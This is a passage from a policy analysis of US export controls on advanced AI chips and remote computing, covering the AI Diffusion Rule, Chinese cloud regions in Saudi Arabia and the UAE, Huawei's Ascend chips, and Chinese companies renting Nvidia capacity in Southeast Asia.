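The Commerce Department first tried to address rented computing on January 29, 2024, when it published a proposed rule for US providers of infrastructure as a service (rented servers, storage and networks). The department relied on emergency powers and two executive orders, one from 2021 on malicious cyber activity and one from October 2023 on AI, rather than on the EAR.

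US providers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, verify the customer's identity and find out who ultimately owned the account. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have had to do the same. Providers would also have had to report to the department when a purchase could let a foreign customer train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The department could then have restricted or banned accounts for particular people or countries.

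Identifying customers would have given the government information it lacked. But the proposal did not require a license, so a Chinese company that gave its real name could have kept renting unless the department took further action. The proposal also covered only US providers and their resellers, so the Singaporean owner in the example above, running its own H100s, would not have had to identify Alibaba to the US government. The department had not finalized the rule by May 2025.

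### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS released a far broader rule on January 13, 2025, a week before the end of the Biden administration. It required a license to send upper-tier chips anywhere in the world, but exceptions and quotas let most of the trade continue. This account follows the law firm King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025).

There were three tiers of countries:

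- **Eighteen partners**, among them Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies headquartered in these countries or the United States could receive chips there under a license exception.
- **Most other countries**, including Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS would presume approval until a country had received chips with an aggregate TPP of 790 million over 2025 to 2027, and would deny applications after that. A country could double its allocation through an agreement with the US government.
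- **Macau and the D:5 countries**, including China, for which BIS presumed denial.

The middle-tier quota corresponds to about 49,900 H100s:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

Under a separate exception for small orders, a buyer could receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million each year, or about 1,700 H100s, without an individual license. Large operators could apply for approved status. If approved, an operator headquartered in the United States or a partner country could build in many countries under one authorization, but could put no more than 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country and no more than 25 percent in all middle-tier countries combined.

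#### Chinese operators under the rule

BIS applied a presumption of denial to license applications from Chinese-headquartered companies in all three tiers, and King & Spalding note that the small-order exception and the approved status excluded these companies too. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary therefore faced about the same restrictions on buying its own H100s as under the 2023 rule.

The rule would have affected Chinese companies mainly by limiting the firms that rented chips to them. A Malaysian firm that bought chips to rent to Chinese customers would have competed with every other buyer in Malaysia for a share of the national quota. Before January 2025, there was no limit on the number of chips such a firm could buy.

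The rule also restricted remote access directly, but only for training the largest models. An operator with approved status needed permission to use its chips to train a closed model with more than 10²⁶ operations for a customer headquartered outside the United States and the eighteen partners. It could still rent chips to such a customer for smaller training runs or for inference.

#### The control on model weights

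A new control on model weights, entry 4E091, used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It covered models that had taken more than that to train, but exempted those with published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best published one. An H100 running at 40 percent of its dense 16-bit speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so 30,000 H100s would need a little over three months for a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

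Sending controlled weights abroad would have required a license, with a presumption of denial unless the recipient was headquartered in the United States or a partner country. From January 2026, recipients using the exception for partners would have had to store the weights in facilities that met BIS standards for physical, personnel and computer security. These standards were the part of the rule most relevant to theft, because the license requirement would not have stopped thieves, while the standards would have made copies held in foreign data centers harder to steal.

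According to King & Spalding, the control also covered weights produced abroad on US-controlled chips, including modified versions of an existing model. A Chinese company that trained a closed model of this size on rented H100s in Malaysia would therefore have needed a US license to send its own weights to Beijing. If BIS could have detected such transfers, the requirement would have made renting abroad much less useful for training the largest models.

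#### The decision not to enforce it

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, told its staff not to enforce it in the meantime and promised to replace it later, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. The headquarters test, which came from the 2023 rule, stayed in force, as did the license requirement for the H20. Because the quotas never took effect, Malaysian and Singaporean companies without a Chinese parent could keep buying H100s with no US limit on the number. Chinese companies increasingly rented this computing capacity.

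BIS issued a warning about those rentals on the same day. Companies that let others use US chips to train Chinese AI models could face penalties if an export violation occurred. Even without a violation, foreign companies could be added to the Entity List if they trained models for Chinese-headquartered customers and those models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Data center owners therefore had some reason to ask what Chinese customers were training, but they still didn't need a license to rent them chips for ordinary commercial models.

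## Chinese cloud regions in the Gulf states

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) host Chinese cloud regions and also buy large numbers of US AI chips. From 2023, suppliers needed a US license to send advanced chips to either country, whoever the buyer was. The US government could therefore question or refuse sales that would have needed no license in Malaysia or Singapore. In July 2026, BIS exempted a short list of recipients in the UAE but none in Saudi Arabia.

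### Alibaba in Dubai and Riyadh

Alibaba launched its Dubai region as part of its November 2016 expansion, through YVOLV, a joint venture with the Dubai developer Meraas (Reuters, 2016). It launched a second Dubai data center in October 2025. Alibaba did not disclose the cost, but said the data center was part of a three-year, 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) investment program (Reuters, *Alibaba's cloud business launches second data centre in Dubai*, 2025).

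Alibaba Cloud's second data center in Dubai adds capacity and gives customers a backup if the first one fails. Dubai Media Office's *Alibaba Cloud Launches Second Data Center in Dubai* (2025) lists databases, storage, networking and AI services among its products. One customer, Wio Bank, planned to build AI agents for banking on Alibaba's Qwen models and host them in Dubai. In September 2026, Alibaba Cloud (2026) said it would expand its UAE data centers again within twelve months.

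Alibaba operates in Saudi Arabia through the Saudi Cloud Computing Company (SCCC), which has several Saudi owners. Alibaba partnered with the telecom operator stc and the investment firm eWTP Arabia Capital in December 2020, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Saudi Arabia all set to be the epicenter of operations* (2020). The three partners set up SCCC in May 2022 with two other shareholders, the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence and the Saudi Information Technology Company. SCCC had capital of 894 million riyals (about $238 million), according to an stc release carried by ANSA (2022). Alibaba had separately committed up to $500 million over five years, Qu reported in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

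SCCC opened two data centers in Riyadh in June 2022. It sold computing, storage, networking and databases, and kept the data in the kingdom. eWTP Arabia's managing partner, quoted by Zawya, expected most of the 16 or more Chinese technology companies his firm had helped enter the region to be among the first customers. Arab News' *Saudi Cloud Computing Co. launches services* (2022) describes these as two of 16 sites across Saudi Arabia, but does not make clear whether the other 14 existed or were planned.

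### Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance in Saudi Arabia

Huawei opened its Riyadh cloud region on September 4, 2023, as its base for serving the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa (Huawei Cloud, 2023). The company had promised that February to invest $400 million over five years. According to Al-Monitor's *China’s Huawei opens cloud data center in Riyadh to grow MENA footprint* (2023), the region would support Saudi government services and Arabic language models. By 2025 it had three availability zones, which are separate sites or groups of sites that can keep working if another fails (Zawya, 2025).

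Tencent took longer. In February 2025 it announced a Saudi region with two availability zones and more than $150 million of investment over several years. Data Center Dynamics (2025) reported this as a launch, although the region was not yet operating. Arab News' *Tencent Cloud accelerates Saudi expansion with new data region, AI services* (2025) reported that in September 2025 a Tencent director said the company was still "building server rooms", and that another executive said it was seeking the approvals needed to serve public and private customers.

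Tencent's Saudi cloud region was in use by the fall of 2026. Telecompaper's *Tencent Cloud modernises infrastructure for digital freight network TruKKer* describes the freight company moving its main systems to the data center there. Jambi's *Tencent Cloud expands Riyadh infrastructure amid global AI growth* (November 2026) reported that Tencent had doubled its active overseas customers in a year.

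The latest provider to arrive is ByteDance, whose business cloud arm, BytePlus, announced a Saudi region with the telecom operator Mobily in September 2026. Mobily will contribute its data center network, and BytePlus will supply the cloud and AI technology. The Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology puts the joint investment above $150 million, while *Mobily, BytePlus announce $120–150mn cloud investment in Saudi Arabia* (Ismail, 2026) reports a lower range.

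### Which accelerators the regions contain

The launch announcements for SCCC and Alibaba's second Dubai site did not name an accelerator, and neither did Tencent's executives when they described the Riyadh region. Alibaba lists Dubai among the locations for Lingjun, its service for large linked clusters, so it presumably has some accelerators there or can obtain them. The listing does not specify the type or number of chips in Dubai. Wio Bank's agents also need accelerators somewhere, but a few servers could be enough for one bank.

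None of this shows that a Chinese provider has H100s or better in its own Gulf region. Alibaba could have legally bought the weaker H20 for Dubai without a license until April 2025, and it could still buy chips such as the L20, which are below the 2023 thresholds. Huawei could not buy these chips without a license, because its Entity List status requires one for far more than advanced accelerators. But it has its own Ascend chips, which it has also offered to Gulf buyers.

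The announced sums limit how large these regions could be. Suppose that Tencent spent its entire $150 million on H100s at $40,000 each, a rough assumed price that includes a share of the server:

150,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 3,750 chips

The actual number of advanced chips would be much lower, and may be zero, since the money also has to pay for ordinary servers, networks and staff. The same calculation gives 12,500 chips for Alibaba's $500 million commitment. Neither figure includes chips that a company might rent from a Gulf owner.

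### A license for every buyer

The 2023 rule required a license to supply AI chips to any buyer in Saudi Arabia or the UAE because both countries were in group D:4. In Malaysia and Singapore, whether a supplier needed a license depended only on who the buyer was.

US controls on chip exports to the Gulf had begun slightly earlier. In August 2023, Nvidia disclosed that the US government had told it to obtain licenses for some A100 and H100 sales to certain customers and regions, including parts of the Middle East.

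If Saudi shareholders control the Saudi Cloud Computing Company (SCCC), its ultimate parent is Saudi, and the headquarters test may not cover it even though Alibaba supplies the technology. A similar venture in Malaysia under Malaysian control could have bought H100s without a license. For SCCC in Riyadh, the supplier has to apply for one, so the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can ask who will run the servers before any chips arrive.

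Unlike a Malaysian company, a Saudi company that wanted to rent H100s to Alibaba needed a license to import them. BIS could grant the license on the condition that Chinese customers did not use the chips.

### What G42 and Humain undertook

The US government had the most leverage over companies that wanted far more chips than Alibaba or Tencent planned to install in the Gulf. One was G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed. G42 had worked with Huawei, and its investment fund had owned shares in ByteDance. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. The fund said in early 2024 that it had sold its Chinese investments, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April.

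Humain is a Saudi AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said in 2025 that the company would not buy equipment from Huawei.

These undertakings cover what the companies buy and own. Removing Chinese equipment from a data center reduces the risk of a Chinese supplier accessing the US hardware beside it, but G42 could still rent Nvidia chips to a Chinese customer. That possibility was one reason G42's licenses were contentious within the US government, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). US law generally keeps the terms of individual licenses confidential, so outsiders cannot check how far G42's licenses restricted Chinese customers.

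The US government made broader agreements with both countries in 2025. Under the May framework with the UAE, the two governments planned a 5-gigawatt group of data centers in Abu Dhabi, starting with 1 gigawatt, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The UAE also promised to bring its security rules closer to US ones and to prevent the diversion of US technology. A preliminary deal allowed it to import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, Freifeld reports.

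The US and Saudi governments signed an AI partnership in November 2025. That month the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. In October 2026 Humain added 84 megawatts of Nvidia computing. An unnamed US customer will use 50 of those, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

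### The UAE exemptions of July 2026

On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE from the D groups to A:5, a group of close allies and partners. That would normally have ended the destination-based license requirement for AI chips, but BIS kept the requirement, with exceptions for named recipients. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists them: UAE government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42, and eight US companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) with their subsidiaries.

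The table shows who needed a license to receive H100s in the UAE before and immediately after the change.

| Recipient in the UAE | November 2023 to July 9, 2026 | From July 10, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud's Dubai region | Yes | Yes |
| Emirati company not on the list | Yes | Yes |
| G42 or Core42 | Yes | No, until April 6, 2027 |
| UAE government agency | Yes | No |
| Microsoft or another listed US company | Yes | No |

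The government's exemption does not cover state-owned companies. BIS said it would look favorably on applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor, but it did not exempt the company. G42 and Core42 can keep their status after April 6, 2027, if they become US companies by then or obtain a new approval. Morgan Lewis notes that BIS did not define what becoming a US company means.

Nothing changed for Alibaba's own purchases. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, BIS had said in guidance that May that the headquarters test applied to Chinese companies wherever they were, and had given the UAE as an example.

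The exemption weakened control over rentals, because BIS could no longer attach conditions to each of G42's shipments. The rule required "all end users" to be approved entities, but BIS had long treated people who used a computer over a network as customers for a service, and nothing in the rule classified them as end users of the chips. From July to November 2026, G42 may therefore have been free under the general rules to rent newly imported chips to a Chinese company for ordinary commercial work, unless its unpublished commitments prevented it.

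A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the change ruled out further debate within the administration about such licenses. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that BIS was giving G42 this access despite reported concerns about US technology reaching China.

The November 2026 rule restored much of the control because its license requirement for data centers that serve Chinese-headquartered companies applies worldwide, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS put the requirement in part 744 of its regulations, which the UAE exemptions do not override under the July rule. G42 therefore appears to need a license again to import chips for a data center that rents Chinese companies more computing power than about 758 H100s provide.

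### Cloud licenses and local data

Saudi Arabia and the UAE regulate cloud providers largely according to the customers they serve and the data they hold. Since 2018 the Saudi telecommunications regulator has had a framework for registering providers and grouping customers' data by sensitivity. Providers need a higher class of registration to handle more sensitive data. Chinese companies can evidently qualify, as Warner (2026) reported in *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia* that Tencent had obtained a license to serve government and financial customers, a year after its executives said they were still seeking approvals.

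In the UAE, data location rules vary more by industry. The central bank requires banks to keep customer and transaction data in the country, and a 2019 federal law restricts sending health data abroad. Alibaba's customers at the second Dubai launch included a bank and a medical billing company.

Rules like these give any foreign provider a reason to build locally. They also make a local region useful to Chinese companies entering the Gulf. Tencent's cloud chief called these companies an important group of customers for the Riyadh region.

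### Why both governments deal with both sides

The Saudi government wants more data centers, and Chinese companies are willing to pay for some of them. Saudi data center capacity rose from 68 megawatts in 2021 to more than 467 megawatts in early 2026, according to the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology. The ministry lists Alibaba Cloud, Oracle and Google among the providers it has attracted. When Tencent announced its Saudi cloud region, a Saudi deputy minister said the region would speed up the adoption of advanced technology and showed confidence in the kingdom's ambition to become a global hub, China Daily reported.

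US companies are investing much more. The Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology announced a Microsoft region for November 2026 and an Amazon region for December, with Amazon planning to spend more than $5.3 billion. Alibaba's main Saudi partner, stc, also agreed in April 2024 to sell more than 100 Oracle cloud services from data centers in the kingdom, according to Oracle (2024).

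The UAE has similar commercial reasons to keep Alibaba, which serves public institutions and private companies there. However, the UAE's largest AI projects rely on US chips. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) describes both countries' plans as a huge bet on Nvidia. Neither government has lost access to those chips by hosting a Chinese region for banks and retailers. Giving Chinese companies large amounts of Nvidia computing power would put that access at greater risk.

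## Chinese-made accelerators in data centers outside China

Huawei has the strongest reason of any Chinese cloud provider to install Chinese-made accelerators abroad, because suppliers need a US license to sell it even ordinary servers. It has offered its own Ascend chips to buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia since 2025, but as of early December 2026 the clearest example of an Ascend cluster for foreign customers was inside China, in Shantou on the southern coast.

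### Why Huawei Cloud is a separate case

BIS put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List on May 16, 2019, and added 46 more affiliates that August. Once a company was listed, suppliers needed a license to send it almost anything subject to the EAR. BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) added another 38 affiliates on August 17, 2020, including 22 cloud companies. Nine of the cloud companies were in mainland China and Hong Kong, and 13 were in other countries, including Singapore, Thailand, Brazil, Chile and South Africa.

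BIS applied a presumption of denial to license applications and allowed no license exceptions. The Commerce Department (2020) said Huawei would otherwise use the affiliates to evade its own listing. The same rule tightened the direct-product provision for foreign-made goods. A Taiwanese factory using certain US technology now needed a license for any sale in which a listed Huawei company was the buyer, an intermediary or the end user, even if the chip was too slow to count as an accelerator.

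Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary could buy H100s without a license until November 2023 and H20s until April 2025. Huawei Cloud's Singapore company could buy neither.

The list was less complete for newer subsidiaries. Huawei's Riyadh region opened in 2023, three years after BIS named the cloud affiliates, so the list may not have covered any new company set up to run it. The affiliates rule of September 2025 would have closed this gap, but BIS suspended it that November and expected the suspension to save companies 245 license applications. According to the suspension notice in the Federal Register, the rule was due to return on November 10, 2026, unless BIS extended the suspension. The rule makes little difference for advanced accelerators, because the headquarters test already applies to every Huawei subsidiary. It matters more for ordinary processors, servers and network equipment.

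### The May 2025 guidance on Ascend chips

BIS also claims authority over the chips that Huawei designs itself. On May 13, 2025, the day it announced it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS published *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)*. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, store, use or service an item if they know, or are aware of a high probability, that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it.

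The legal argument has four steps:

1. A Chinese-designed chip fast enough to fall under entry 3A090 was probably designed with US software or made on equipment derived from US technology. It is therefore probably subject to the EAR, wherever the factory is.
2. The designer probably needed a license to send its design files to the factory, and the factory probably needed one to send back the finished chips. The involvement of certain Entity List companies would also have required a license.
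3. If nobody obtained those licenses, someone broke the rules in producing the chip.
4. BIS has now told the public all this, so a company that uses the chip can no longer easily claim ignorance.

BIS listed the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D but said the list was not exhaustive. Penalties could include fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges. BIS exempted companies that obtain a chip only to analyze it. It told everyone else to confirm with their supplier that the necessary licenses existed, though few of Huawei's customers are likely to get such a confirmation.

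Lichtenbaum (2025), a lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, points out a precedent for the guidance in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*. In 2022 BIS began publishing lists of aircraft that had apparently flown to Russia in breach of US controls, which put anyone servicing those planes on notice. The precedent is not exact, because the lists identified individual planes, whereas the guidance presumes a violation for a whole class of chips.

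BIS officials have since told industry groups that they interpret the prohibition as covering companies that supply parts for others to build into Ascend servers, or that update software supporting the chip. Lichtenbaum considers the legal basis for this unclear, since a parts supplier is arguably not using or servicing the chip itself.

The ban on storing an item could apply to a colocation provider that only houses Ascend servers. BIS did not address whether a customer who remotely runs a model on a rented Ascend chip is "using" it.

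#### The revision

In its first announcement, BIS said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" could violate US export controls. It removed the phrase within days, during a dispute with Beijing, according to The Star's *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies* (2025). BIS's revised press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), describes the guidance only as alerting industry to the risks of using Chinese chips.

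China's Commerce Ministry said the substance of the guidance had not changed, the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported. The text supports that reading, because BIS still addresses it to companies "in the United States and abroad". The ministry also threatened legal consequences for anyone who helped carry out the US measures (Lim, 2025, *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips*). A Malaysian company that did business in both the United States and China could therefore risk US penalties for using Ascend chips, or Chinese penalties for refusing them because of the guidance.

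### Malaysia's announcement and its retraction

On May 19, 2025, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said the country would be the first to activate Ascend servers "at national scale" and would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's main AI product by 2026. It is unclear whether she meant chips or servers. A Malaysian company, Skyvast, was to run the cloud. Developing Telecoms reported that, according to Teo, the cloud's first version already hosted a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on eight Ascend chips.

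David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, responded on X that "the full Chinese stack is here". On May 20, Teo's office retracted her remarks about Huawei without giving a reason. The next day the trade ministry said the government had not developed, endorsed or coordinated the project.

Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none. Skyvast could still have borrowed the eight chips or obtained them from another supplier. But the episode provides no firm evidence of more than one server in Malaysia, and even that one is unconfirmed.

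### Offers to the Gulf and Thailand

In July 2025 Huawei was trying to sell its older Ascend 910B chips to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Seeks AI Chip Clients in Middle East, Southeast Asia* (2025). The quantities were in the low thousands, while the two Gulf countries had recently made deals for well over a million Nvidia and AMD chips, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025), which carried Bloomberg's text.

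No deal was final at that point. The Jerusalem Post reported that parties in the UAE had shown no interest and that the status of the Thai talks was unclear. In Saudi Arabia, Humain had ruled out buying from Huawei.

Huawei also offered these customers remote access to its CloudMatrix 384, an AI system in China, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Looks to Sell Ascend 910B* (2025). By late 2026, remote access was the more advanced part of Huawei's foreign business.

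### What Huawei offered abroad in 2026

In June 2026 Mark Chen, the head of Huawei Cloud in Latin America, confirmed that the company was studying whether to run its newest chips, the Ascend 950 family, in its services there. He gave no timeline and said the chips were still in the early stages of deployment in China (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

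In September Malaysia was again considering Ascend chips, this time the 910C, for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) government AI project meant to keep national data under domestic control. Malaysia had not announced a supplier, and the number of chips was unclear (Wang 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*). The 910C is one of the three chips that BIS named in its guidance.

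Two weeks later, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei had put its worldwide chip rollout on hold. The article attributed the decision to a shortage of chips for Chinese customers.

Huawei nevertheless continued to sell computing to foreigners. In November a 1 billion yuan ($150 million) cluster of Ascend 950DT chips opened in Shantou, beside a landing station for undersea cables, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post. Foreign users send their data to Shantou and receive a model's output. The chips stay in China, so Huawei needs neither a building abroad nor a host government's approval. But because the data goes to China, users such as the Emirati banks that must keep customer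 data in the UAE cannot use the service.

On November 30 Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 cluster service to overseas customers, two months after it went on sale in China (TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026)). According to Huawei, the service can sustain a training run for 40 days and recover from a failure within ten minutes. Chips in China can serve overseas customers, as those in the Shantou cluster do, so the launch isn't evidence that Huawei has installed the 950 in Singapore or Riyadh. There is no confirmed deployment of Ascend 950 chips outside China.

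### Alibaba's own chips and the Malaysian data centers

Alibaba designs accelerators through its chip unit, T-Head, and sells them as Zhenwu. In November 2026, Alibaba opened its sixth data center in Malaysia, the third in its new Johor region. Some coverage linked the opening to Alibaba's plans for its own chips. ServerNews' *Alibaba запустила шестой ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026), which relays Data Center Dynamics, says in its headline that Alibaba bet on replacing foreign AI chips.

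The article reports the Johor opening and, separately, a statement Alibaba made around the time of its quarterly results that domestic chips will make up a growing share of its overall infrastructure as T-Head's production increases. Alibaba did not say that the Malaysian sites use Zhenwu chips. When it launched the Johor region in June, its Malaysian general manager talked about Alibaba Cloud's reliability and low latency for local businesses.

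The only large Zhenwu installation in the same report is a 10,000-chip cluster in southern China, which China Telecom owns and runs and which may grow to 100,000 chips. Alibaba could install Zhenwu chips in Johor without a US license if they fall outside the EAR. But if a Zhenwu chip reaches the 3A090 thresholds, BIS's presumption applies to it just as it does to an Ascend.

### Computing power and memory

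When Huawei announced the Ascend 950DT in September 2025, it gave the chip's peak speed as 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

1,000 × 8 = a TPP of 8,000

This is about half the H100's figure and well above the 4,800 threshold, so the guidance covers the 950DT even though BIS did not name it. The table's last column shows how many chips it takes to hold a model with a trillion one-byte weights.

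| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory speed | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 13 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4 TB/s | 11 |
| Ascend 950DT, as announced | 8,000 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 7 |

On paper, the 950DT is a better chip than the H20. Its large memory suits it to inference, and DeepSeek already runs its latest models on the 950 family, Patrick reports. But developers still have to adapt software written for Nvidia chips.

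The economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, gives a lower estimate. She puts the 950DT and the Siyuan 590, from the Chinese designer Cambricon, at 55 to 75 percent below the H100, without specifying the measure. At that level, matching one H100 would take 2.2 to 4 of these chips, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are much faster than the H100.

Huawei plans to release two AI chips in 2027, the 960DT in the first quarter and the 960PR in the third (AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026)). The 960DT will have 288 gigabytes of memory, twice as much as the 950DT. Huawei also compensates for weaker chips by linking more of them in clusters of up to 15,488, which requires a large supply of chips.

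### Supply

Huawei can sell far more chips in China than it can make. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). By Garcia Herrero's range, they would equal 40,000 to 72,000 H100s. Alibaba and ByteDance have also bought 950-series chips. Eric Xu of Huawei says Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

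Production is hard to expand. Garcia Herrero notes that Chinese AI chip designers compete with makers of phone and car chips for limited capacity at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. The November 2026 rule also requires a license for foreign manufacturers such as TSMC and Samsung to make chips designed in China.

### Whether Chinese chips can replace US ones abroad

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued in May 2025 that US export controls were a "failure" because they encouraged China to develop its own chips. Sacks made a similar argument about host countries, presenting the Malaysian announcement as proof that the administration was right to drop the AI Diffusion Rule.

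The two Malaysian episodes are weak evidence for this. In May 2025 Malaysian companies without a Chinese parent could buy Nvidia chips without a US license, and BIS had abandoned the rule's quotas six days before Teo spoke. These companies still could in September 2026, when the government was considering the 910C. Fear of future controls may have contributed, but so may price or the wish for a second supplier.

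The argument became stronger in November 2026, when most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia began to need a license for advanced US chips. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) quotes data center specialist Chen Jingwei, who expects some operators there to try alternatives, including Chinese chips, although these "still need time to mature".

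Huawei's chip shortage matters less for a small government project than for a commercial data center. Its decision to shelve the global rollout supports the usual objection that the company has few chips to spare, but three thousand would be under 2 percent of DeepSeek's planned cluster. Huawei could find that many for a customer it particularly wanted, and they might be enough for a government that needed computing only for its own services.

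Chinese companies that rent computing in Southeast Asia need far more chips, and they went abroad largely to use Nvidia's. For training, an Ascend chip in Johor has little advantage over one in Shenzhen, unless electricity or space is easier to get in Johor. It is more useful for serving local customers who need their data nearby. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expects the new restrictions on remote access to hurt China's AI industry in the short term but speed up the development of alternatives, ServerNews reports. An industry insider told Yicai Global that Chinese companies will build new data centers at home with domestic servers in 2027, even if progress is slower and returns are lower. Those data centers will compete with any overseas buyer for the same chips.

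## 2024 to 2026: ByteDance, Tencent and others obtain Nvidia computing abroad

Chinese companies that wanted Nvidia's best chips after November 2023 mostly rented them. ByteDance made the largest known deals, with the US company Oracle and Singapore's Aolani Cloud. Tencent appears to rent from a Japanese firm, and the start-up INF Tech uses a cluster in Jakarta.

Most of the information about these deals comes from the Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times and the technology news site The Information. All three relied heavily on unnamed sources, though some of the chips' owners have since confirmed parts of the reporting. The main source on Oracle's business in Southeast Asia is the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Its *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025) estimates the size of the clusters in megawatts rather than chips.

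| User | Owner of the chips | Place | Chips | Value | Original source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Oracle | United States | Number unknown | Unknown | The Information, two unnamed people |
| ByteDance | Oracle | Johor area | Number unknown; 600 to 700 MW forecast for mid-2026 | Unknown | Ontiveros and colleagues, analysts' estimate |
| Unnamed Chinese company | Unnamed | Malaysia | About 300 servers | Unknown | Wall Street Journal, June 2025 |
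| INF Tech | Indosat | Jakarta | About 2,300 Blackwells | About $100 million (hardware) | Wall Street Journal, November 2025 |
| Tencent | Datasection | Osaka area and Sydney | Much of a stock of 15,000 Blackwells | Over $1.2 billion (rental contracts) | Financial Times and Barron's, December 2025 |
| ByteDance | Aolani | Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s, planned | Over $2.5 billion (hardware) | Wall Street Journal, March 2026 |

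### How the companies divided ownership

The Aolani deal shows why these arrangements were lawful. Nvidia sells chips to Aivres, a California company that builds them into servers. Aivres supplies the servers to Aolani in Malaysia, where sales required a license only for certain buyers. Aolani has a Cayman Islands holding company and no known Chinese parent, so the headquarters test apparently did not apply. ByteDance uses the servers remotely, and BIS treated remote use as a service.

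Nvidia defended the deal on these grounds, with a spokesperson saying the rules "allow clouds to be built and operated outside controlled countries", according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Nvidia also said its finance and compliance teams vet every cloud partner before it can receive chips. Nvidia profits from the sale, so its opinion is not independent. The article's subheading describes BIS as "on board", but the text quotes nobody from BIS. Still, Tan reads the rules the same way, and BIS later wrote a new rule to restrict such rentals, which suggests the existing rules allowed them.

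The legal position would have been less clear if ByteDance had paid for the hardware in advance, because a supplier might then have known that the chips were really for a Chinese company. Tom's Hardware reports that initial payments had been made and that it was unclear who was funding the expansion.

### ByteDance and Oracle

ByteDance's first known large source of rented Nvidia chips was in the United States. In 2024 The Information reported that ByteDance had been renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle for use there. China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, had sought a similar deal with other cloud providers, and Alibaba and Tencent had talked with Nvidia about obtaining the chips for US data centers they ran themselves. The report describes only talks, not completed deals, for the other three companies.

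Tan suspects that Chinese companies prefer to rent computing power in third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily in the United States. Ontiveros and colleagues believe that ByteDance has a few sizable deals with Oracle in the United States, notably in northern Virginia, but that most of the growth in their business has been around Singapore, the neighboring Malaysian state of Johor and the Indonesian island of Batam. They describe ByteDance as Oracle's largest GPU customer. In June 2025 they expected the two companies' largest shared cluster to reach 600 to 700 megawatts within a year and perhaps 2 gigawatts by 2028.

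SemiAnalysis tracks data centers site by site and publishes pictures of them, so its evidence about the buildings is fairly good. It has weaker evidence about who uses them, saying only that it is "widely believed" that most of Oracle's GPU capacity in the region goes to ByteDance. The megawatt figures for 2026 and 2028 are forecasts.

### Training moves offshore in 2025

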